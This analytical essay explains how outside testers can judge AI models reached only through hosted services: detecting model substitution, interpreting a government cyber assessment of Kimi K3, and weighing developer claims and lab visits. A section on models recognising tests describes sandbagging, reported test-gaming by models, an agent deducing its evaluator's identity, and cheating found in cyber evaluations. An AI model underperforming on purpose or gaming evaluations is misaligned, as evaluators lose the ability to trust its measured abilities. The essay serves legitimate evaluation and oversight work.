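Testers need an account before they can ask anything. A foreign service may require a local phone number, an identity check or a company registration, and its terms of use may forbid systematic testing. Testers who meet these requirements reveal who they are. Those who use an intermediary risk losing access partway through the test, and they rely on another party whose honesty they cannot check.

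Chinese researchers who study American models already have this problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's API directly, and that Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. Many researchers turn to unofficial resellers, which the paper calls "shadow APIs". Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs used in 187 academic papers. Most of those papers' authors worked at institutions in places where access is restricted, such as China.

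Zhang and colleagues compared three of these resellers with the official services. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the medical questions in the MedQA benchmark correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each reseller. The team also tried to identify the models behind 24 reseller endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model). It compared their answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this check and three more deviated substantially. A Chinese institute that relied on one of these resellers could badly underestimate an American model. However, the check is probabilistic, and a low score can also come from an unstable service, so the results do not prove that the resellers swapped models on purpose.

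Once a tester sends a question, the provider has it. A held-out benchmark is then no longer secret from the provider, which could train its next model on the tasks. Agent tests reveal even more, because after each step the agent sends the server the files it has read and the output of its commands. Testers can write new tasks for every evaluation, but then they cannot easily compare the scores with last year's.

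A provider that recognises a test can choose which model answers it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could compare incoming questions with known benchmarks, send the matches to the genuine model and answer everything else with a cheaper one. The provider could also identify testers by account name or payment record. If it wanted a foreign government to underestimate its capabilities, it could instead give recognised testers a weaker model. The paper does not report catching any provider using these tactics.

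The server may run a compressed model, add hidden instructions to each question or change how randomly the model picks its words. The provider may also update the model between tests. Filters can block or alter the model's answers, as they did in Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek.

Testers may not see the model's reasoning either. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) assumes that outside auditors have a fixed interface and no access to internal logs, and tries to verify a model's identity from summaries of its reasoning alone. The full reasoning can show whether a model worked out an answer, remembered it or noticed that the question looked like a test, but a summary may leave all of that out.

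### Comparing the service with a reference copy

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one odd answer does not show that a provider has swapped the model. Testers need to compare many answers from the service with many from a reference copy, a version of the model they trust. They can then estimate how often a difference as large as the one they found would arise by chance if both sets of answers came from the same model.

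Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced this approach to auditing language models. Their test takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character or word fragment. It then combines three averages:

difference = match within the reference sample + match within the service's sample − 2 × match between the samples

Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 22, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at 18. The difference is 20 + 22 − 2 × 18 = 6. If the same model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero.

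To check whether chance could easily explain a difference of 6, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the difference. If only 3 of 1,000 such splits give 6 or more, chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt. They set it to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. Its median detection rate was 77.4% for compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. The test detected every swap between different models, except swaps between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three in four.

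"Model Equality Testing" audited 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta had published the weights, so the team could compare each endpoint's answers with those of a reliable reference copy. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from the reference copy's. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his tie to the company, and the team published its code so that others can repeat the audit.

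A detected difference does not mean that the model is weaker. On a coding test, some endpoints wrote noticeably different answers but were right about as often. The statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

### Why the tests can miss a substitution

A provider can replace only some of its answers. When Cai and colleagues took a fifth of the answers from a compressed model and the rest from the original, the equality test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service by mistake. With smaller models, the test usually missed the compressed version even when every answer came from it, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported.

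Other simple checks did no better. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style could not tell compressed models from uncompressed ones; its accuracy was around 50%. Asking a model its name usually reveals its family at best, and the provider can override the answer with a hidden instruction.

Undetected compression often makes little difference to an estimate of capability. In the same study, compression lowered Llama 3 70B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 78.2% to 77.8%. It could matter more for small models, since Llama 3 8B fell from about 20% to 15% on a mathematics test. A provider can mislead a tester much more by serving an older or smaller model, but that swap is usually easier to detect.

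The tests can also flag a provider that is serving the model it claims to serve. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time, but also flagged the same model 61% of the time when only its reasoning effort had changed. Many hosted models let the user or the provider adjust that setting, so a flag may mean only that the provider has reduced computing time.

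*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such honest differences. It uses a local copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each answer from the service is. For every word fragment, s is the actual surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability that the local model gives it), H is the surprise the local model would expect at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. The score for a whole answer is

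z = sum of (s − H) / √(sum of σ²)

The method then adjusts for the service's randomness setting, so that the scores centre on zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. It also runs the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate settings and takes its limit for that count from the setting that produces the most answers above 3.

On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. Two older methods, the equality test and a rank test, detected no substitution in the main comparison once the company had calibrated them to tolerate the same honest settings. The rank test takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local reference model. *DiFR* (2025) explains that it checks whether the service's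 answers are spread evenly across the local model's probability rankings. TokenRhythm adapted both older methods itself, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

One failure especially relevant to foreign testers occurred when answers from an older Qwen model, served on its developer's own platform, replaced some of the newer model's answers. Under ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected the swap when 10% of answers were replaced, and detected it only 7% of the time when 25% were. When another company served the same older model, the detection rates were 69% and 98%.

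### When there is no reference copy

All these audits need a reference that the tester trusts. For an open-weight model, the reference is the published weights. When Zhang and colleagues audited resellers, it was the official API. A foreign tester of a model such as Qwen4-Max can usually rely on neither, because the official API is itself in doubt. The smaller open-weight models that Alibaba promised cannot serve as a reference, because their answers would differ from the flagship's even if Alibaba were honest.

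Some services return the probabilities the model assigned to its words. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely candidates at each step, while Anthropic returned none. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence available from software alone, but an outsider needs a copy of the model to compare them against. With complete probabilities, an outsider can work out some of a model's internal dimensions without a copy. After researchers showed how to reconstruct the complete probabilities through some APIs, several major providers removed or restricted the feature the researchers had used.

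Without a trusted copy of the model, testers can still compare the service with itself. Gao and colleagues suggest using an API's earlier answers as the reference, which shows whether the service has changed. Testers could use the same calculation to compare answers given to an identified government account with those given to an anonymous one, or the service sold abroad with the one sold at home. A clear difference would be a reason to distrust the results. But if a provider gives every foreign customer the same weakened model from the first day, none of these comparisons will detect it.

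The audits so far concern companies that cut corners to save money, mostly resellers or hosts of other companies' models. They are weak evidence of how often a leading developer would deceive a foreign government, because the developer would have a different motive. Special hardware could let a provider prove which model it is running, but only if the provider agrees to take part.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

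The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), had to work within some of these limits when they assessed the cyber abilities of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. They published a preliminary assessment on July 23, 2026. Moonshot had launched the model a week earlier and promised the weights by July 27. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* (Callahan, 2026) confirms that the open release came after the assessment.

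The institutes therefore did not use publicly released weights. They write that they ran only a selective set of tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which suggests they used a hosted service. They do not say whose servers they used or what the obstacle was. They may have limited the tests to avoid exposing their secret tasks. AISI had also said that month that it would test K3 on the same basis as earlier open models once the weights were out, and it had not used the developers' own services for those models.

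| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 ExploitBench tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The figures for GLM-5.2's full-control attacks and the American ExploitBench average come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2's score of 24% is about three percentage points above its score in CAISI's separate July assessment, so small differences on this benchmark deserve little weight. K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is more convincing, partly because K3 also got further through the simulated attack on a corporate network.

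The institutes switched off the outer safeguards of the American models but could test K3 only as its host served it. That would normally put K3 at a disadvantage, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so refusals probably explain little of the gap between K3 and the American models.

The assessment has other limits. The institutes estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a larger margin of error than those for the other models. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms and included a route to the target by design. K3 also started with access to the network.

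K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, but its true success rate could be well above or below 10%. If the runs are independent, the result is reasonably compatible with any rate in the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A model with the lowest of these rates would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and a model with the highest would have the same chance of succeeding no more than once.

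| True success rate per run | Chance of no more than one success in ten runs | Chance of at least one success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Almost 100% | 3% |
| 10% | 74% | 65% |
| 30% | 15% | 97% |
| 45% | 2% | Over 99% |
| 60% | 0.2% | Over 99% |

A model whose true success rate is 30% would do no better than K3 in about 15% of such tests, so ten runs are too few to distinguish K3 from that model. To tell a 10% success rate reliably from a 30% one, testers would need about 60 runs of each model. The difference matters to a defender because an attacker with ten attempts would almost always succeed at least once at a 30% rate, but at 10% would fail on all ten about a third of the time.

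The best American models had completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts. The gap between K3 and the model with six completions is only borderline evidence that K3 was behind, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time. The average number of steps completed is better evidence, because it uses the progress made in every run. The ExploitBench results are also better evidence, because K3 failed to gain full control in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in about half.

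The Decoder suggested that K3 might be weak in cyber because Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. A US official had accused Moonshot of this practice, known as distillation. Distillation could explain K3's uneven abilities, but Moonshot may also have put less work into cyber. It is impossible to tell from the institutes' scores how K3 acquired its abilities.

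The public release in July removed the main obstacle to a fuller test. But AISI's list of publications, which had entries up to October 26, still included no assessment of K3 beyond the preliminary one.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest provider cannot guarantee that the model will behave normally. Researchers have observed evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They fear that a model with this awareness might sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can.

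*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports on tests by Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory. The laboratory used a test designed by Anthropic to put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. Within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost 80%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a statement that the scenario was probably fictional.

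The article's headline goes further than these findings. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, warned that models could use their awareness to pass safety tests and then behave differently after release. But a model can notice that a scenario is artificial without gaming it. The scenarios also tested models' behaviour rather than their capabilities, and a model can recognise a mathematics benchmark and still perform at its best.

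Agents can also learn who is testing them. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April 2026, describes how the institute put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test environment and told it to find out where it was. OpenClaw identified AISI by name, worked out an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. When the staff hid some of the clues, it found others. Removing every detail might not help, since an empty environment also looks like a test.

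OpenClaw was following instructions, so the experiment shows what an agent can find out, but not whether it would look unprompted. AISI described deliberate underperformance as a possibility that researchers were still studying. But with a foreign hosted model, the provider could learn as much as the agent does, because the agent's findings are sent to the provider's server in the next request.

A tester can sometimes spot clumsy sandbagging from the answers alone. Someone guessing at 100 questions with four options each would get about 25 right. A model that gets only 10 right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But the answers won't reveal a model that convincingly imitates a weaker one. Testers with access to the weights could examine the model's internal workings or train it further to see whether hidden ability appears. Testers with only an interface cannot tell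 whether a low score comes from such imitation, a filter, a substituted model or a real lack of skill.

### What a success or a failure supports

A single success can show that a service can do a task, but testers still have to check how it succeeded. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model may also have memorised the answer, or the provider may have recognised the tester and supplied a stronger model than its customers get.

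Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching those systems. AISI concluded that the failure did not necessarily show that Mythos was bad at attacking them. On the cyber ranges, the model was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit might have produced a better result.

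| Result through the interface | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves a new task, and the record shows no cheating | The service can do at least this | Every customer gets the same ability, or the developer has nothing stronger |
| It succeeds once in ten runs | Success is possible under these conditions | It succeeds 10% of the time, or less often than a model that succeeded three times |
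| It fails every run | This setup did not produce a success within the budget | The model cannot do it |
| It refuses | The service blocked or declined this request | The model lacks the ability |
| It scores below a rival tested without filters | The service performed worse in this comparison | The underlying model is weaker |
| Its answers differ from last month's | Something in the service has probably changed | The provider has switched to a weaker model |
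| Its answers match a trusted reference copy | The test found no difference | The provider never substitutes another model |
| It remarks that it is being tested | It recognised the test | It deliberately lowered its score |

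## Weighing claims, demonstrations and visits

No test of Qwen4-Max could establish what it cost to train, which chips Alibaba used or how good the company's next model will be. For this, a foreign assessor depends on what developers and officials say and what visitors report. Some of these accounts deserve far more weight than others.

### Four questions and a calculation

An assessor can begin by asking who makes the claim, whether they are in a position to know, what they gain if others believe it, and what they could easily have shown but did not. The answers help with the hardest question, which is how likely the same report would be if the claim were false. A developer looking for investors, for example, will call its next model excellent whether or not it is, so an assessor learns almost nothing from the praise.

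Bayes' rule turns that last question into arithmetic:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

In this invented example, a foreign developer claims to have an unreleased model that finds serious software flaws by itself. An assessor gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. The developer then holds a guided demonstration, in which its staff pick a program and the model finds a flaw. A developer with such a model might succeed 90% of the time, while one without it might succeed 45% of the time by picking a program with a flaw its staff already knew about. A successful demonstration is therefore twice as likely if the claim is true, so the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

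Later the developer reports flaws in widely used programs, and the people who maintain those programs confirm that the flaws are real and new. If that is ten times as likely when the claim is true, the odds rise to 20 to 9, or about 69%. The result also depends on where the assessor started:

| Starting probability | After the guided demonstration | After the checkable result as well |
|---|---|---|
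| 1% | 2% | 17% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% |
| 30% | 46% | 90% |

The assessor can apply the same formula to a refusal. Suppose the developer will not let the assessor choose a program, and that 60% of honest developers would refuse, compared with 90% of bluffers. The assessor multiplies the odds by two-thirds, and the probability falls from 69% to about 60%. The drop is small because honest developers also have secrets to protect.

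These ratios are all guesses, but writing them down lets two assessors who disagree find out whether they started from different probabilities or interpreted the demonstration differently.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the model's training cost at $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In the same passage, DeepSeek said the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips, because it is a rental price for one training run.

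Many readers nevertheless thought that building a leading AI model cost about $6 million. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. That same month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly in line with the existing fall in training costs. He said his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei had interests of his own, since he runs a competitor and supports chip controls on China.

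The two large figures are compatible because one is the cost of a single run, while the other is the cost of machines that DeepSeek could use for many runs and for serving customers.

Outsiders can partly check the smaller figure. DeepSeek stated that V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that training would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the stated chip-hours gives about 330 trillion operations a second per chip, which is plausible because it is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. The published weights confirm the model's size, but outsiders have only DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens and the chip-hours.

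DeepSeek's claim was therefore probably accurate for what it covered, and most of the confusion came from readers who ignored the exclusions. DeepSeek could have cleared up the confusion by publishing its total spending and the number of chips it owned. American export controls gave the company a reason to keep quiet about the chips.

### Z.ai and the Huawei chips

Z.ai's claim that it trained GLM-5.2 only on Huawei chips is harder to check. CAISI downloaded the model and measured its abilities, but a model's weights do not record which chips produced them.

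Z.ai would have reason to make this claim whether or not it was true. The US government put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025, so any recent purchase of advanced Nvidia chips would raise legal questions. Success with Huawei's chips also suits Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American suppliers.

Some outside evidence makes the claim less likely. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited Z.ai and several of its competitors a few weeks before GLM-5.2 came out. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports that Nvidia chips were the "gold standard" for training and that every developer wanted more of them. People spoke well of Huawei's chips for inference (running a finished model). His account describes the industry in general, and a blacklisted company might be an exception because it had less choice.

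The word "only" also needs a definition, because Z.ai could have trained the final model on Huawei chips after running early experiments on Nvidia's, or after using a model trained on Nvidia chips to write some of the training text. Logs of the training run, with chip counts and speeds, would be much better evidence than a press statement. An outside engineer could provide even better evidence by repeating a short stretch of the training on Huawei hardware.

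### Why a developer might play down its strength

Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder and chief scientist, has made statements that seem to conflict. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he warned a conference at Tsinghua University in Beijing that China's gap with the United States "may in fact be widening", because American companies had many unreleased models. In June he forecast a Chinese model of the same class as Anthropic's Mythos.

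Both statements could be right, because a Chinese company could match Mythos while American companies had something better that nobody outside had seen. Tang's motives could also differ between the two. A forecast of success helps Z.ai with customers and investors, while a warning about a widening gap supports a request for chips and money. The January warning carries some extra weight because Tang said that the open models his own company sells could give a misleading picture of the race.

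The forecast is hard to score because "Mythos-class" has no agreed meaning. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym but trailed it badly on ExploitBench, so Tang and a sceptic could each cite a test in their favour. A forecast that named the test, the date and the tester would be easier to score.

Other speakers at the January conference put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and that Chinese companies used most of theirs to meet daily demand from users. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and thought a Chinese company could become the world's leading AI company in that period.

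A Chinese developer may gain from looking weak if it wants Washington to relax chip controls or Beijing to allow more imports. At the time of the conference, Beijing was reportedly urging some companies to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips. The draft export rules have added another reason since October 2026, because they would put "global leading" models under licence. American developers have reasons to overstate Chinese capabilities, because a strong rival helps them argue against regulation at home, and also to understate them, because a large American lead reassures their investors.

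Commentators have fixed interests too. In May, *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026), an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia by a critic of the Chinese government, described Chinese progress as heavily dependent on theft and smuggling. In July, *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who called such accusations groundless. The newspaper would probably have quoted such experts whatever the facts were. Neither article should change an estimate much unless it gives evidence that readers can check.

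Documents that companies write for other purposes can be more useful. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, point out that Chinese laboratories have to reveal which skills they need to hire the right people. A job posting can also exaggerate, but a company that misdescribes a job to impress foreign analysts will attract the wrong applicants.

### Visits to Chinese laboratories

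In late April and early May 2026, a group of American and British writers and researchers toured China's leading AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax. Several of the visitors published accounts, based mostly on conversations with staff.

The most useful passages in visitors' accounts record hosts admitting something unflattering. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes engineers who built their models with Anthropic's Claude Code, although the service is blocked in China. One researcher relied on Western evaluators to judge new models because Chinese benchmarks were not considered reliable. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026), by Kevin Xu, reports that some laboratories split their chips 3:1:1 between research and the two main stages of training. When the visitors told one group of researchers how many chips OpenAI has per researcher,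 their jaws dropped, a reaction that is hard to fake.

Another member of the group also concludes, in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, that a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese AI back. Laboratories that want more American chips would benefit from telling American visitors this. But Lin had described the same shortage to a Chinese audience in January, so the hosts are less likely to have invented it for foreigners.

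The visitors were open about the limits of what they saw. The Lingua Sinica writer warned that the sources were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". Xu wrote that some laboratories were perhaps using smuggled chips, but that the group did not press its hosts about this for fear of being rude. He also combined what he heard into composite observations without naming the laboratories, so readers cannot trace a particular statement to the company that made it. Matt White of the Linux Foundation, who wrote *Eight Days in China* (2026), visited the same cities that April. He relied on private talks and had been building relationships in China's AI community for years.

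The Beijing News quoted an anonymous source who said that Chinese developers had more practical experience than the visiting scholars, and that the trip was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. When Lambert wrote that the laboratories felt more like an ecosystem than "battling tribes", a reader who claimed to work at one of them replied that the rivalry was real and that people had probably not wanted to show it to a visitor.

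Lambert first attributed the researchers' reluctance to discuss wider social questions to humility, but later corrected himself, adding that the system in which they grew up discourages such debate. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, gave politics more weight in her account, *Mandate of AI*, which describes the industry as "confined by vessels not of its own making".

These replies dispute the visitors' judgement or correct details. There appears to be no documented case of a government or research institute rejecting a visitor's account of a Chinese AI laboratory outright because the hosts had arranged the visit.

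Six accounts of one trip may be worth little more than one account if the writers heard the same people in the same rooms. Suppose each writer reports that the laboratories seemed confident, and one such report would double the odds of some claim. Treating the six reports as independent would raise a 10% starting probability to 88%, while counting them as one would raise it to only 18%. A later trip by other people adds more evidence. For example, after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories define artificial general intelligence as AI "smart enough to do human work", which is close to what the spring visitors had heard.

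### When to discount a visitor's report

The usual objections to visitors' reports are that the hosts chose the route and the demonstration, that the visitor did not control what went into the machine, and that the visitor wants to be invited back.

Hosts choose where visitors go and whom they meet. The investor Kai-Fu Lee invited a group to tour companies in China in 2026. The journalist Michael Isikoff, who went on the trip, wrote in SpyTalk that he and Jon Finer, a former White House official, could not attend a lunch with the president of Alibaba.com. Their colleagues later told them that the executive had said nothing sensitive. Isikoff paid for the trip himself, which removed one possible reason to flatter his hosts, but he had no say over whom he met.

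Li (2026), in *What the Engagement Debate Misses*, describes a 2025 delegation's visit to a data industry park outside Shanghai. A single employee led the visitors through a vast, empty exhibition hall and showed them promotional videos. Li, who grew up in China, wondered whether the park had brought the employee in for the occasion but did not ask. *What a visit to China’s AI labs reveals* (South China Morning Post, 2026) recounts a reporter's tour of AI institutes the next summer. The reporter saw a wall-sized ink painting that showed chipmakers as mountains, and staff reminded the guests that it was art, not an official statement of facts. The newspaper disclosed that Alibaba owns it and that Ant Group, one of the companies on the tour, is an Alibaba affiliate.

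Language narrows the sample further. The economist Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion's *How much can you really learn about a country from visiting it?* that short-term visitors mostly meet people who speak English and like foreign countries. He was writing about whether China wants a war, but the young researchers who follow American AI debates on X are selected in a similar way.

Wanting to return can put visitors under serious pressure. The former New York Times correspondent Jane Perlez told Czin and Hass (2026), in *What's lost when reporters leave China?*, that only about 30 Western journalists remain in the country. Beijing steers them towards what she calls the "shiny bauble beat" of robots, electric cars and AI. The Times has one correspondent there, down from eight, and China recently expelled another. As Perlez understands it, the authorities were angry that the paper had invited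 Taiwan's president to speak at a conference by video.

Each objection is sound in some cases and weak in others:

| Objection | It is sound when | It is weak when |
|---|---|---|
| The hosts chose the route | The visitor generalises from the places they showed | The visitor reports something the hosts would have preferred to hide |
| The hosts chose the demonstration | Staff could have rehearsed it or picked an easy case | Others can repeat it elsewhere |
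| The visitor did not control the inputs | A stored answer, a person or another model could have produced the output | The visitor supplied a fresh task and kept a full record |
| The visitor wants to return | The account flatters the hosts | The account embarrasses them |

Dismissing every visitor's account also loses the reports that embarrass the hosts, which are often the most informative. Visitors are more likely to get such reports if they ask unexpected questions. Lingua Sinica's author asked the head of public relations at a company that sells AI toys and wearables how many AI products she had at home. She had no prepared answer, and said she had two fluffy toys and a translator. This is only one anecdote, and it concerns use rather than capability.

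A report with no details deserves very little weight. *Gwern on creating your own AI race*, an online discussion, quotes a traveller to China who sensed "quiet confidence" in the chip industry but could not say more about what he had learned. People in a failing industry might also sound confident to a guest, and his account gives readers no other evidence.

### The centrifuge hall at Yongbyon

Nuclear analysts faced the same problem in November 2010, when North Korea showed a uranium enrichment plant to Siegfried Hecker, an American expert and former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Hecker had been to the country six times before, and to its Yongbyon nuclear complex three times. On those trips, officials had denied that they were enriching uranium. Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, describes seeing more than a thousand centrifuges,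 the spinning machines that separate uranium for reactor fuel or bombs, from an observation deck. He had expected a few small groups of them.

Hecker's hosts hurried the group along and volunteered nothing. When he pressed them, they said the hall contained 2,000 centrifuges, could do 8,000 units of separation work a year and was already running. Hecker could not confirm that it was operating. The control room had screens full of numbers, but his guides moved him past too quickly for him to read them.

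The visit was very strong evidence that North Korea had a serious programme, but weak evidence that the plant worked. The country could hardly have shown Hecker such a hall without having obtained or built a large number of centrifuges. However, a finished plant that did not yet work would have looked much the same from the deck. Hecker thought it usually took longer to get so many machines running, and concluded that North Korea had either done it or would probably be able to soon.

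Hecker could still check some of the hosts' statements against each other. Their figures implied four units of work per centrifuge a year. By his numbers, Iran was getting about one unit from each of its simpler machines. The engineer had said that the rotors contained iron, which suggested a faster steel design, so a higher output made sense. The match does not prove that the machines were spinning, because the engineer could have worked out a suitable figure from the design.

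The hosts may also have revealed more than they intended. They said they had started building in April 2009 and finished a few days before the visit. Hecker later wrote in APS, a publication of the American Physical Society, that what he saw proved the country had been working on enrichment for many years. He worried most about a second plant he had not seen. Foreign analysts had missed the plant he visited, although it stood in the middle of a site they were watching.

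Other writers did not always repeat Hecker's caution. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korea* (2010), a blog post from two days after his report, describes the 2,000 centrifuges as "currently enriching" uranium, but Hecker wrote "We cannot confirm" in his slides, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies published. Albright and Brannan (2011) kept the condition in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, writing that North Korea had outdone Iran if its oral statements were accurate. Isikoff's story also became firmer in retelling. Perlez said that Lee himself had barred the two men from the Alibaba lunch, but Isikoff's article does not identify who made the decision. An assessor who reads only the retelling may therefore get a firmer claim than the witness made.

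Satellite pictures later added evidence that did not depend on the hosts. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) identifies a second hall of similar size in an image from June 2013. A government is less likely to double the size of a plant that does not work, although the picture cannot show what happens inside.

A visitor to an AI data centre would be in Hecker's position, able to count the racks of chips but not to see which model they were training or how well the training was going.

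### Gareth Jones and the Soviet famine

In March 1933 the Welsh journalist Gareth Jones got off a train in Soviet Ukraine and walked through villages and collective farms without an official guide. Peasants told him that they had no bread and that people were dying. He then went to Berlin and announced on March 29 that there was famine in the Soviet Union.

Walter Duranty, The New York Times correspondent in Moscow, contradicted Jones two days later under the headline "Russians Hungry, But Not Starving". Duranty called Jones's judgement hasty because it rested on a walk of about 40 miles near one city. He conceded that many people were dying of diseases caused by malnutrition, but denied that they were starving to death.

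Duranty's objection to the size of the sample was fair, and Jones answered it in a letter to the newspaper that May. Independently of his walk, he had spoken to 20 to 30 foreign diplomats, to peasants who had fled to the towns and to other journalists, and had read letters from German settlers. Jones was right, and historians now count the deaths in the millions.

The usual reasons to discount a visitor's report applied more to Jones's critics than to Jones. He had left the arranged route, and his report angered the government whose permission he needed to return. The correspondents in Moscow needed Soviet visas and worked under censors. One of them, Eugene Lyons, wrote in *Assignment in Utopia* (1937) that they had agreed with a Soviet press official to deny Jones's story, at a time when they wanted to cover the trial of a group of British engineers. Lyons was writing four years later, but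 the admission disgraced him, which is a reason to believe it.

In 1933, an assessor who only counted experienced observers would have sided with Duranty, while one who asked what each man would lose by telling the truth would have favoured Jones. A lone dissenter can be wrong, but Jones's case was strong because several kinds of evidence supported it.

### Results that outsiders can check

A developer can persuade foreigners without letting them in by publishing something they can verify themselves, and open weights are the clearest example. Xu heard the head of one Chinese laboratory tell his researchers that if they thought their model was good, they should release it and prove it to the community. A promise to release weights by a set date also has some value, because a company that expected outside testing to disprove its claims would have a reason not to name one. Moonshot made such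 a promise when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro with its own favourable benchmark results, saying that the full weights would follow by November 4, 2026, as Willison noted.

Developers can also publish a model's work without releasing the model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that it said an unreleased model had written. The Next Web reported that the manuscripts included a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

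Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof contains the definitions, the statement and every step in code, and a small program accepts it only if each step follows from the ones before. A mathematician in Beijing can run that program without an OpenAI account, and the result does not depend on OpenAI's honesty. Readers still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript and that the proof does not assume anything it should prove. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

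The proofs are strong evidence that OpenAI can produce new mathematics on a large scale. Without a model that could do this, the company would have needed a large team of mathematicians to write the results in secret. The manuscripts are weaker evidence that the model worked alone. A correct proof does not show who chose the problem, how much help the model had, how many attempts failed or how much the computing cost. It also has little bearing on whether the model could break into a computer network.

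Claims about hacking are harder to publish safely, which is one reason foreigners may doubt what Anthropic says about Mythos. The company gains from a reputation for building the most powerful models, and most critics cannot test a model that is too dangerous to release. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and found it very capable. That answers part of the objection for a British reader, but a Chinese official may reply that Britain is a close ally of the United States.

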